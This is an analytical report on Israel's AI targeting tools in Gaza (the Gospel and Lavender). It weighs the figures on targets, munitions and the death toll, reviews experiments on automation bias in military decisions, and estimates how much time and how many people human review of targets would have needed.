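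At the turn of the year, the newspaper Israel Hayom reported that troops had to be surer of their targets before firing, and that commanders had refused air support in two cases. It attributed the change to pressure from President Biden, who had called on 14 December for more care with civilian lives. The military told JNS that its rules for direct threats had not changed and that it updates its general policy from time to time (*US pressure causes Israel to tighten rules of engagement*).

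The timing makes it doubtful that pressure was the main cause. The tighter limits on air strikes started in November, so Biden's remarks in December can't have prompted them, though American officials may have pressed Israel privately before then. According to Ynet's summary, the military dropped fewer bombs because it wanted to conserve munitions.

### Targets found and munitions dropped

Aviv Kohavi's comparison of 100 targets a day with 50 a year refers to the 11-day war of May 2021. As quoted in The Jewish Press (2024), he also said that the military attacked half of the new targets, which most retellings omit. If the system had kept up 100 targets a day for all 11 days, it would have produced 1,100, and the air force would have struck 550.

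Kohavi made a more modest claim while he was still chief of staff. JNS reported that he told a conference in November 2022 that military intelligence now produced as many targets in a month as it once had in a year. That is a twelvefold increase, compared with the 730-fold increase implied by his other figures. Both statements may be accurate, since the 730-fold figure compares a wartime peak in Gaza with slow peacetime years. The twelvefold figure appears to describe ordinary output, so it is probably the better guide to what the software added on a normal day.

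Neither rate could have kept pace with the opening of the war in 2023. In the first 48 hours, the military carried out 750 strikes a day, more than seven times the number of new targets Kohavi had claimed per day. Most of the targets came from a stock that the military had built up beforehand, which ran out within days. According to the Times, the military began to rely heavily on the Gospel and other AI tools only after that. Software had contributed to the older stock too, because the Gospel had been finding targets since at least 2021.

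The Israeli military said in a blog post of 2 November 2023 that the Gospel was producing targets quickly from the latest intelligence, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). According to van der Hoeven's *AI picks targets in Gaza war*, the military also said on its website that its "target factory" had run around the clock in the first month of the war.

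By the end of this phase, Israel had dropped nearly 30,000 bombs and other munitions, more than in the following eight months combined. According to an article for the Lieber Institute, Lavender produced at least 37,000 recommendations within six weeks, or about 880 a day. That is more names than munitions, and one building can take several bombs. If these figures are roughly right, Israel no longer lacked targets by mid-November, and the supply of bombs and aircraft was more likely to limit the campaign.

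The effects of individual strikes are better documented than how their targets were chosen. Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, and at least 2,040 in total, according to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Airwars can establish from names, photographs and local reports that a family died in a house, but it can't determine whether an analyst or a program first put that house on a target list.

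### The companies behind the computing

The military relied partly on commercial suppliers for storage and software, including the Microsoft and OpenAI models whose use rose steeply after the war began. In *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, Sophia Goodfriend also names Google, Amazon and Meta. The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others.

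The best-documented case concerns Google. The New York Times had reported the month before that Israeli forces were using Google's photo-recognition software to identify people in Gaza. Cheyne Anderson, a Google engineer who campaigns against the company's work for the Israeli military, told Goodfriend that such software is trained on family photographs and isn't made for life-or-death use. He said this broke Google's policies, which forbid using the product to promote activities that cause serious and immediate harm. Workers at Google and Amazon had protested their employers' contracts with the Israeli military before the war.

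Goodfriend also writes that Meta's moderation algorithms help Israeli systems rate how likely people are to join militant groups. She doesn't explain how the data gets from Meta to those systems. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International warned that the companies risked liability for aiding and abetting serious crimes. A prosecutor would have to connect a particular service with a particular unlawful attack, and couldn't do that from the total amount of data on a server.

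In September 2025 Microsoft went further than the other suppliers. It said it had disabled some cloud-storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The decision did not cover all of Microsoft's business with the military. Suppliers can withdraw their tools, but they have no say over how many civilians an officer may endanger.

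### Counting the dead

Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 dead in the first two months of the war, more than 45,000 by December 2024 and 62,192 by August 2025. The last figure is from DW's *Israeli data shows civilians make up at least 83% of Gaza dead* (2025). Local Call found that the Israeli military considers the ministry's totals reliable, though critics point out that Hamas runs the ministry. The ministry doesn't separate fighters from civilians, so the dispute is mostly about how many of the dead were civilians.

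The count probably misses people, such as those still under rubble. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* cites studies suggesting an undercount of perhaps several tens of thousands. Researchers can estimate how many are missing by comparing separate lists of the dead, a method called capture–recapture. If one list has 1,000 names, another has 500, and 250 names appear on both, the first list includes half of the names on the second. If it also includes half of all deaths, the true total is about 2,000. The estimate is too low if the same deaths tend to appear on both lists, for example because both rely on hospitals, and too high if clerks fail to match two spellings of one name.

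A United Nations analysis published in November 2024 found that women and children made up 70 percent of those killed up to April of that year, according to Common Dreams. Age and sex are easier to establish than membership of an armed group, but they don't show how many of the dead were civilians, because many of the men were civilians too.

In their August 2025 investigation, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call tried to measure that share directly. They obtained totals from an Israeli military intelligence database that listed 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database marked 7,330 of them as certainly killed and 1,570 as probably killed, or 8,900 in total. The health ministry's death toll was then 53,000. Subtracting the militants leaves 44,100 people, or 83 percent of the dead.

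The result depends heavily on the number of militants, so it helps to put other Israeli figures into the same calculation.

| Source of the militant figure | Militants killed | Civilian share of 53,000 dead | Civilians per militant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, certain deaths only | 7,330 | 86 percent | 6.2 |
| Database, certain and probable | 8,900 | 83 percent | 5.0 |
| Halevi, January 2025 | 20,000 | 62 percent | 1.7 |
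| Military sources cited by an Israeli research centre, June 2025 | 23,000 | 57 percent | 1.3 |

Most of the dead are civilians even by the highest of these figures. Israeli officials had claimed a lower proportion of civilians. A military spokesman said in December 2023 that two civilians had died for every militant, and Netanyahu later put the ratio at about one to one. For the two-to-one ratio to hold in May 2025, the military would have had to kill about 17,700 militants, nearly twice the militant deaths recorded in the database.

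The investigation's own sources said that the database left out militants whom nobody could identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group, so the "at least" in the headline is too strong. Including the uncounted dead would raise the civilian share, but only if fewer than about one in six of them were militants. The reporters saw totals rather than names, so they could not check any entry.

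In July the military confirmed that it kept such a count, called the process complex and did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later it asked to rephrase its answer and said that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but it did not give the correct figures. Other systems may hold more names. But the military's public figures for militants killed had been erratic, falling from 13,000 to 12,000 within a week in February 2024, and from 17,000 in August to 14,000 in October. A security source explained that early counts relied on commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed, while the database counts person by person.

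The other side partly agrees. Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials told the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada in December 2024 that they had lost about 6,500 members, though they have their own reason to understate their losses.

Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks civilian deaths worldwide, told the reporters that such a high civilian share was very rare for a whole war. Newsweek, after interviewing Israeli and American officers and looking at classified strike data, argued that the toll was high but not disproportionate to the scale of the attacks. Legally, proportionality applies to each attack, and there is no permitted ratio for a whole war.

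### Would it have happened without the software?

The argument that software was the cause begins with Yossi Sariel, who wrote in a 2021 book that a machine would remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Ben Daniel argues that this happened. Radeljić (2026) goes further in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, calling AI an "active participant" in mass violence that lets a state deny intent and blame errors on the machine. The depleted stock of targets supports part of this argument. Without new names and buildings, officers would have had to bomb old targets again, slow down, or hit places with no recorded military purpose.

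Goodfriend puts the responsibility on commanders and ministers. The experts she interviewed stressed that people had decided whom the military could kill at home and how many bystanders could die in each strike. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told her that the technology is problematic, but that how it is used comes down to "human decisions". The writer Brian Merchant said AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted. +972's report on "power targets", republished by Progressive Hub, fits this view, because those targets included high-rise blocks, which an army can find without an algorithm.

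The two sides reach different conclusions, but both accounts point to human decisions as well as AI tools. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) summarises press allegations that AI tools were at the centre of "an overly permissive air campaign", so the allegations concern the permissiveness as well as the tools. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* argues that the military struck with near-complete knowledge of the expected casualties and that its lawyers approved every target. If so, the deaths resulted from human decisions rather than computer errors. The claim about knowledge is hard to reconcile with the phone-activity model that the Times described, though officers who choose to use a crude estimate are also making a decision.

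The death toll alone cannot settle the dispute, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose software raises the number of strikes from 50 to 200 a day, and looser orders raise the average number of civilians killed per strike from 0.5 to 2.

| | Strict orders (0.5 per strike) | Loose orders (2 per strike) |
|---|---|---|
| Without software (50 strikes a day) | 25 deaths a day | 100 deaths a day |
| With software (200 strikes a day) | 100 deaths a day | 400 deaths a day |

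Either removing the software or restoring the strict orders would prevent 300 of the 400 deaths. Their effects multiply, so the deaths can't be divided into a percentage caused by each. The total of 400 deaths alone also doesn't distinguish this case from one with 800 strikes and an average of 0.5 deaths per strike. In reality the causes are even harder to separate, because delegated approval also raises the number of strikes, and a wrong name on a list also raises the number of civilians killed.

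The health ministry's totals work out to about 250 deaths a day in the first two months and roughly 80 a day over the following year. The decline coincided with tighter limits and fewer bombs, but families had also moved and the fighting had changed. Any of these could explain part of the decline.

In May 2021 the Israeli military already had software that generated targets but mostly kept its older limits on civilian harm, and the war killed hundreds of people rather than tens of thousands. This suggests that the software alone doesn't produce a death toll like that of the war that began in 2023, although the 2021 war was short and involved no ground invasion.

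In the other episode, in the summer of 2026, the military raised the approval level for certain strikes as high as the chief of staff, according to Ynet's *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'*. It had announced killings almost daily in June and July, but after the change, an officer said, several days in a row passed without a strike, even when troops saw armed men deep inside Hamas-held territory. Nobody reported any change to the software. An order can therefore stop strikes however many targets a program proposes. This doesn't show that orders alone could have supplied the thousands of new targets the military wanted in October 2023.

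### Records that would separate the causes

The most useful record would be a log of strikes showing whether each target came from the pre-war stock, an analyst, the Gospel, Lavender or troops on the ground. It would also need to list the target's rank, the approving officer's level, the expected number of civilian deaths and the number found afterwards. Researchers could then see the effect of the orders by comparing strikes from the same source before and after the November 2023 tightening, and the effect of the software by comparing strikes from different sources within the same week and under the same limits.

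Error rates for each source would also help if they were compared for targets of similar rank, because analysts had more information about senior men.

The military already has something close to an independent check on Lavender. The investigation's sources said that the database of 47,653 names came from the armed groups' own captured documents. Comparing it with the 37,000 people Lavender marked would show how many of them the groups counted as members. A missing name wouldn't prove that a man was a civilian, because the documents may be incomplete, but a large number of missing names would be hard to explain that way.

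Comparisons with other wars are less useful, because armies differ in several ways. In *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, Lattimer (2023) judged from the bombing of Jabalia that Israel's tolerance for civilian deaths was several times that of the United States in its war against Islamic State. The two armies also seem to have different rules for software. According to an Economist report relayed by Hvylya, a general said that Israel gave target-generating systems more autonomy than he would ever have been allowed to give them. A higher death toll in the Israeli campaign could come from either difference, or from Gaza's density and closed borders, which left most families with nowhere to go.

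## Experiments and surveys: how people check a machine's recommendation

No one has run a controlled experiment on target review inside either war. The Israeli officer B. said he added nothing to Lavender's list beyond a stamp of approval, but his recollection doesn't show how often trained reviewers catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers elsewhere have tested how often students, members of the public and officer cadets catch such mistakes, using recommendations that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

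### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, illustrate automation bias with two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Both resulted partly from faults in the automatic tracking and identification functions of Patriot air-defence missiles and partly from an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship's crew shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the computer's correct identification of it as civilian.

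Accepting advice is only a mistake if the person could have done better without it. Suppose an operator identifies 70 of 100 aircraft correctly, a program identifies 90, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 aircraft. The program will be right in 27 of those cases and the operator in seven. If she can't tell which seven they are, she should follow the program every time. Her review is useful only if she has information that helps her pick out some of the seven.

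### How a reviewer can agree 95 percent of the time and add nothing

Armies could easily count how often officers reject a recommendation, but that count is a poor measure of how well officers review them. In the invented example below, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Right advice approved (of 900) | Wrong advice approved (of 100) | Agreement with the program | Wrong entries among those approved |
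|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 900 | 100 | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| Rejects every twentieth entry without looking | 855 | 95 | 95 percent | 10 percent |
| Examines each entry and catches some errors | 890 | 60 | 95 percent | 6.3 percent |

The officer who rejects every twentieth entry spares five wrongly listed people, as many as rejecting entries at random at the same rate would spare on average. His approved list has the same error rate as the program's. The careful officer agrees with the program just as often but catches 40 of the 100 errors. The difference between them shows up when we compare how often each rejects wrong advice with how often each rejects right advice. Both rates are 5 percent for the first officer, while the careful officer rejects 40 percent of wrong advice and about 1 percent of right advice.

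Experiments often find that people benefit from a machine's help mainly when the machine is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement matters most. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the AI's two best answers made them much more accurate on the 46 but brought no meaningful gain on the 76.

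An average score can also hide a change in how much evidence people require before they say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who received no recommendations kept a cautious threshold, while recommendations made others readier to say yes without changing their overall performance. An accuracy score counts approving a civilian as a target and passing over a fighter as one error each, so in target review this shift could lead to more civilian deaths without lowering the score.

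### Nine thousand adults and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the first large experiment on this question with a military task. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned a few features that distinguished their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's, then practised on five pictures and received feedback. After that, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

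After each answer, most participants received a recommendation. The researchers attributed it at random to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was correct. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they could. The researchers had expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, reasoning that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The results fit that prediction, though the differences were modest. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated rate of changing an answer was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Describing the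 AI as well tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. Success in practice made a larger difference. People who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

Some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so not every changed answer was a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. Many could barely do the task, so they had little judgement of their own to give up.

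The experiment can't isolate the effect of time either. The harder rounds had both a shorter time limit and more heavily obscured pictures, and they always came last. Answers changed about 3.5 points more often in those rounds, but the cause could have been the time limit, the pictures or fatigue.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

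| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9 percent (20 of 516) | 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

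The most quoted figures, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public, understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are percentages of all rounds, including those in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public almost one time in five. These rates still include people whose first answer was already wrong, so the advice couldn't mislead them. If participants did as well in the scored rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11 percent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 percent of the public's.

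The figure of about 45 percent for distrust is probably too high, because the count seems to include people who were already right, received advice that agreed with them and had nothing to change. The paper describes its test as covering advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the 1,592 rounds are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the public received any AI advice. If the count covered only contradictory advice, and about half of the advice was correct, the figure would mean that people ignored nine out of ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

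The gap in automation bias is more convincing. It remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI, and it corresponds to roughly 60 percent lower odds of following wrong advice. Cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it wasn't (4.6 percent), while the matched public did so at nearly the same rate in both cases.

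Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. All the cadets attended an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier. The academy also selects its students, so the cadets may have been better at the task or more willing to concentrate.

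### When nobody can check the answer

People followed a machine far more often in a simulated drone strike. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible and agreed or disagreed at random.

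In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, the figure was 67.3 percent. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

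Participants had unlimited time, but the symbol was gone, so looking at the picture again didn't help. In the easier rounds of the West Point experiment, the evidence stayed on the screen. This is probably a large part of why the cadets resisted wrong advice so much better, although the participants and the measures also differed.

The participants in the drone experiment took some care. They were less likely to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", and less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Those who changed their answers had been less sure of them. In the laboratory, their initial confidence was about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. Participants deferred because they were unsure and thought the robot was competent.

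Some judgements in war, such as how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify, have no correct answer to check against. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested one such judgement with 62 American cadets who had worked for three months in a simulated command post with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one.

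The adviser next recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original answer. Some might have changed their answers without any advice, but the study had no group that answered three times unadvised to test this. Still, the cadets gave a robot's moral advice about as much weight as a person's. An officer deciding whether a strike is proportionate may be just as open to a program's suggestion, especially if no one offers the opposite view.

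### What time can buy

Time pressure makes people less accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it makes them rely more on machines. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people searching bags for a target were right 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high pressure, mostly because they missed more targets. An automated aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3 percent with the aid and 88.3 percent without it.

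The title of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* gives its main finding. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes the wider evidence as mixed. Some experiments found more reliance on automation when time was short and others found less, so the effect may depend on the task.

The time a check needs also varies greatly. In one experiment cited in the face-matching study, people deciding whether two faces matched were about 60 percent accurate after 0.2 seconds and nearly 90 percent accurate after two seconds, which was as accurate as they were with no time limit. In another, even professional examiners did worse with two seconds than with 30. People under no time pressure usually take five or six seconds. The 20 seconds that B. reported would be ample for comparing two photographs, but not for reading intercepted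 messages and working out whether a man belongs to Hamas's military wing.

### Information, authority and feedback

More time helps only if the reviewer can examine evidence that doesn't come from the program. A second source, such as live video of a truck or an informant's report, can expose an error in the program's recommendation. A file that the program compiled from the same phone data will usually repeat the error.

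It also matters whether people decide before or after seeing the machine's answer. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer working through a list sees the machine's answer first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which found that performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong about a pair of faces, cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on the AI if they first decide independently. An interceptor crew could label the object before the software shows its own label, although with a fast target they may not have time.

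In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people a simulated task of managing uncrewed vehicles. Participants seemed to examine the supporting information more closely when the system made no recommendation, but they decided faster and more accurately when it made one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* concerns a similar task. The distinction in its title matters for Lavender, because a score shows how strongly the program ranks someone, but an officer needs the reasons behind the score to find a mistake.

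None of the military experiments varied the reviewer's authority to refuse. Participants could reject every recommendation without penalty, and the drone robot told them that the decision was theirs. Lavender's reviewers described pressure for more targets and little freedom to question its output. An officer working under those conditions may know that the list contains mistakes and approve names because his commanders have accepted those mistakes, not because of automation bias.

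Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction, arguing that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures. Citing the Washington Post, they say in a footnote that early reports of Lavender's reviewers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and they attribute the outcome to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. But some of the Post's sources described minimal checks or none. Both readings still place much of the responsibility with people above the reviewers, so training reviewers against automation bias wouldn't address it.

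Feedback is the least tested of these conditions. Horowitz and Kahn gave it only during practice, and Holbrook and colleagues gave none. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people can learn how far to trust an AI even when nobody tells them the right answers, by watching how it performs on cases they are sure about. A Ukrainian analyst can do this because many of the vehicles that software marks on her screen are plainly tanks or plainly not, but an officer reading unfamiliar names has few such clear cases.

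A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A program that is right nine times in ten may therefore get less scrutiny than a less accurate one.

### What publics and officers say about delegating a strike

Most people surveyed accept some military uses of AI but are least comfortable with machines that kill without a person involved. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

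The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Respondents found it more acceptable to use AI to identify potential targets for future air strikes. That is close to what the Gospel reportedly does, but the question left out how carefully anyone would check the targets. Respondents could therefore have given the same answer whether they pictured a team of analysts reviewing each target or one person approving it with a single click.

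Respondents' general views of AI shaped their answers more than moral principle did. Each additional point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was not clearly linked to overall support, though it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system. People who considered AI riskier were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared other countries would build such weapons first.

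Neither this survey nor Horowitz and Kahn's experiment included Ukraine or Israel. Jungherr and colleagues note that they left out people in active conflict zones. Someone whose city comes under drone attack every week may weigh a machine's mistakes differently from someone in Spain, but these data can't show how.

Evidence on officers is thinner. According to Kahn and colleagues, surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, show that American military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armies should use and supervise it. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' own study were enthusiastic about AI's benefits, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans. In the public sample, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points. Once the researchers accounted for attending West Point, neither trust in AI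 nor knowledge of it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

### How far the results carry over to war

The percentages from these experiments can't be used as error rates for Kyiv or Tel Aviv, where the real rates could be higher or lower. Bored participants, for example, may make the problem look worse than it is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on work that suited their field. On that evidence, an experienced analyst with a proper file should do better than an online worker.

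Other differences probably make reviewing targets harder in war. A volunteer judges ten aircraft in about 12 minutes, while an officer may review dozens of names a day for weeks. Unlike the volunteers, an officer may be shouted at for rejecting too many targets or may have just lost a friend. Grief might make him accept a doubtful target more readily or, as B. believed, make his judgement worse than the program's. No experiment here tested either possibility.

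Experimenters chose at random which recommendations would be wrong, so many mistakes concerned pictures that were easy to judge. A real program, however, tends to fail on difficult cases. A civilian whom Lavender wrongly marked would probably also look like a militant to an officer reading the same data, so reviewers would catch fewer of these errors than of errors assigned at random.

The aircraft test is therefore a better guide to Ukraine, where a pilot or analyst usually compares a label with a picture, than to Gaza, where reviewers reportedly checked names. The Gaza review was more like the drone experiment, in which the reviewer had no evidence left to examine. Even for Ukraine, the experiments apply only to things that software marks, because they measured only how people respond to advice.

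An army could test its own reviewers without waiting for better laboratory studies. It could mix into their ordinary work a few old cases whose correct answers are now known, including some wrong recommendations, and block those cases from reaching an aircrew. To measure how much review adds, the army could compare the share of wrong recommendations that officers rejected with the share of right ones they rejected. It could also check whether officers rejected fewer errors in weeks when commanders demanded more targets.

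## Before-and-after comparison: how fast human review thinned

No army is known to have published a test of its own reviewers, so the change in human review has to be inferred from times and counts that officers, manufacturers and reporters happened to mention. These figures measure three different things.

Checking time is the minutes a person spends deciding whether a proposed target is what the file or picture suggests. Coverage is the share of targets that a person checks individually. The decision gap is the time between the last human decision and the impact.

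The average review time per target can hide how many targets nobody checked. An office with 50 working hours for 1,000 targets could spend three minutes on each, or 30 minutes on 100 of them and none on the other 900. The average is three minutes either way.

Checking time and the decision gap are even easier to confuse, because the best-known figure for each is about 20 seconds. The Israeli officer B. said he spent 20 seconds looking at each name from Lavender before deciding. In Ukraine, a drone that locks on 500 m from its target and flies at an assumed 25 m/s (90 km/h) takes 20 seconds to arrive, but those seconds begin after the pilot has decided, and the pilot may have watched the target for ten minutes before locking on. More checking time generally makes a mistake less likely, while a longer decision gap gives the situation more time to change.

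B.'s 20-second review could also happen hours before the bombing. He told Abraham that the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his unit had marked. If an officer marked a house at 11 p.m. and nobody checked it again, six hours passed between the review and the bombing. Abraham's sources said the target was sometimes not at home when the bomb fell, because officers hadn't verified his location in real time.

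The often-quoted times for Ukraine, which fell from 20 minutes to between three and five, cover the whole process from the report of a target to the first artillery rounds. They include the time messages spent waiting for someone to pass them on, so they are none of these measures.

### What a check costs in working hours

The working hours needed for review equal the number of targets multiplied by the time spent on each. The table applies this to the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked and assumes that reviewers work 12 hours a day without days off. Six weeks is roughly how long Lavender reportedly took to produce that many names.

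| Time per name | Working hours for 37,000 names | Reviewers needed to finish in two weeks | Reviewers needed to finish in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (B.'s estimate) | 206 | 1 or 2 | 1, working part-time |
| 3 minutes (the shortest vetting time reported by The Washington Post) | 1,850 | about 11 | about 4 |
| 30 minutes (assumed) | 18,500 | about 110 | about 37 |
| 5 hours (the longest vetting time reported by the Post) | 185,000 | about 1,100 | about 370 |

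The target centre's roughly 300 soldiers could have spent half an hour on each name, though many of them were also vetting buildings. Five hours per name would have been impossible even if all of them had worked on nothing else for six weeks. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". By this arithmetic, he was right if he meant a review lasting hours, but not if he meant one lasting 30 minutes.

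Careful review would have taken more hours than the table shows. A second, independent reviewer would double the hours. People in Gaza were also changing phones and addresses, so a careful check from early October might have needed repeating by November.

In Opinio Juris, the war-crimes researcher Christopher Elliott made a similar calculation for lawyers. The air force had announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. A former Israeli legal adviser had accepted 50 as a close estimate of the maximum number of lawyers on rotation at the responsible headquarters, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were on duty for targeting at any time. To review every target, each of those ten would have had about 17 minutes per target. Elliott found it implausible that they could review diligently at that pace.

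The military's own count may have been lower. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* quotes an official figure of 2,687 targets for the first five days, which would give the same ten lawyers about 27 minutes per target. Many of the targets had passed a legal check before the war, so the lawyers might only have needed to look for changes.

In a comment on Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that armies don't need a lawyer to review every target file. He called such review a best practice when feasible, and said it had sometimes prevented civilian deaths in the thousands of files he had handled. He had worked mostly in counter-insurgency, where there were fewer targets. Elliott replied that no Israeli troops were on the ground in Gaza when the bombing began, so many of the targets struck in the first week were probably not urgent enough to justify a shortened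 procedure.

### How Israel checked targets before October 2023

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date, according to the Post. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it before it entered the target bank, the military's stock of approved targets. Abraham's sources described the process for targeting a person as "complex and lengthy." Neither account gives a number of hours, so it is impossible to calculate how much shorter B.'s 20 seconds were.

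Aviv Kohavi's figure of 50 new targets a year can't fill that gap, because he didn't say how many analysts did the work. Also, at that rate, the military would have needed more than a century to find the targets it struck in the 2014 war.

The number of targets struck in each campaign is better documented. The figures below come from +972 Magazine, which took the 2023 total from the Israeli military and the earlier totals from several sources.

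| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| May 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| From 7 October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was two to four times as high as in the earlier wars, and the military sustained it for longer than in any of them except the 2014 war. Intelligence officers who had served in 2014 and 2021 told the magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after striking 100 to 200 a day for ten days to three weeks.

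The 2021 war is the most useful comparison, because the software was already in use. A Unit 8200 commander said data science had helped the military hit 450 targets in that war, or 30 percent of the total. Yet the number of targets hit per day stayed within the range of earlier campaigns. A security official who had taken part in earlier operations said that a strike on a house wasn't always approved even if it would kill no more than five civilians, and that only a senior commander's presence could justify such a strike.

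Human review of the buildings that the Gospel recommended as targets may have begun to thin before October 2023. The military created its AI-based target division in 2019. Someone who worked there told +972 Magazine that staff followed a checklist and had "no time to delve deep into the target", and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The magazine doesn't specify which years this describes. If it describes the years before the war, the war caused less of the thinning than a comparison with the old target bank suggests.

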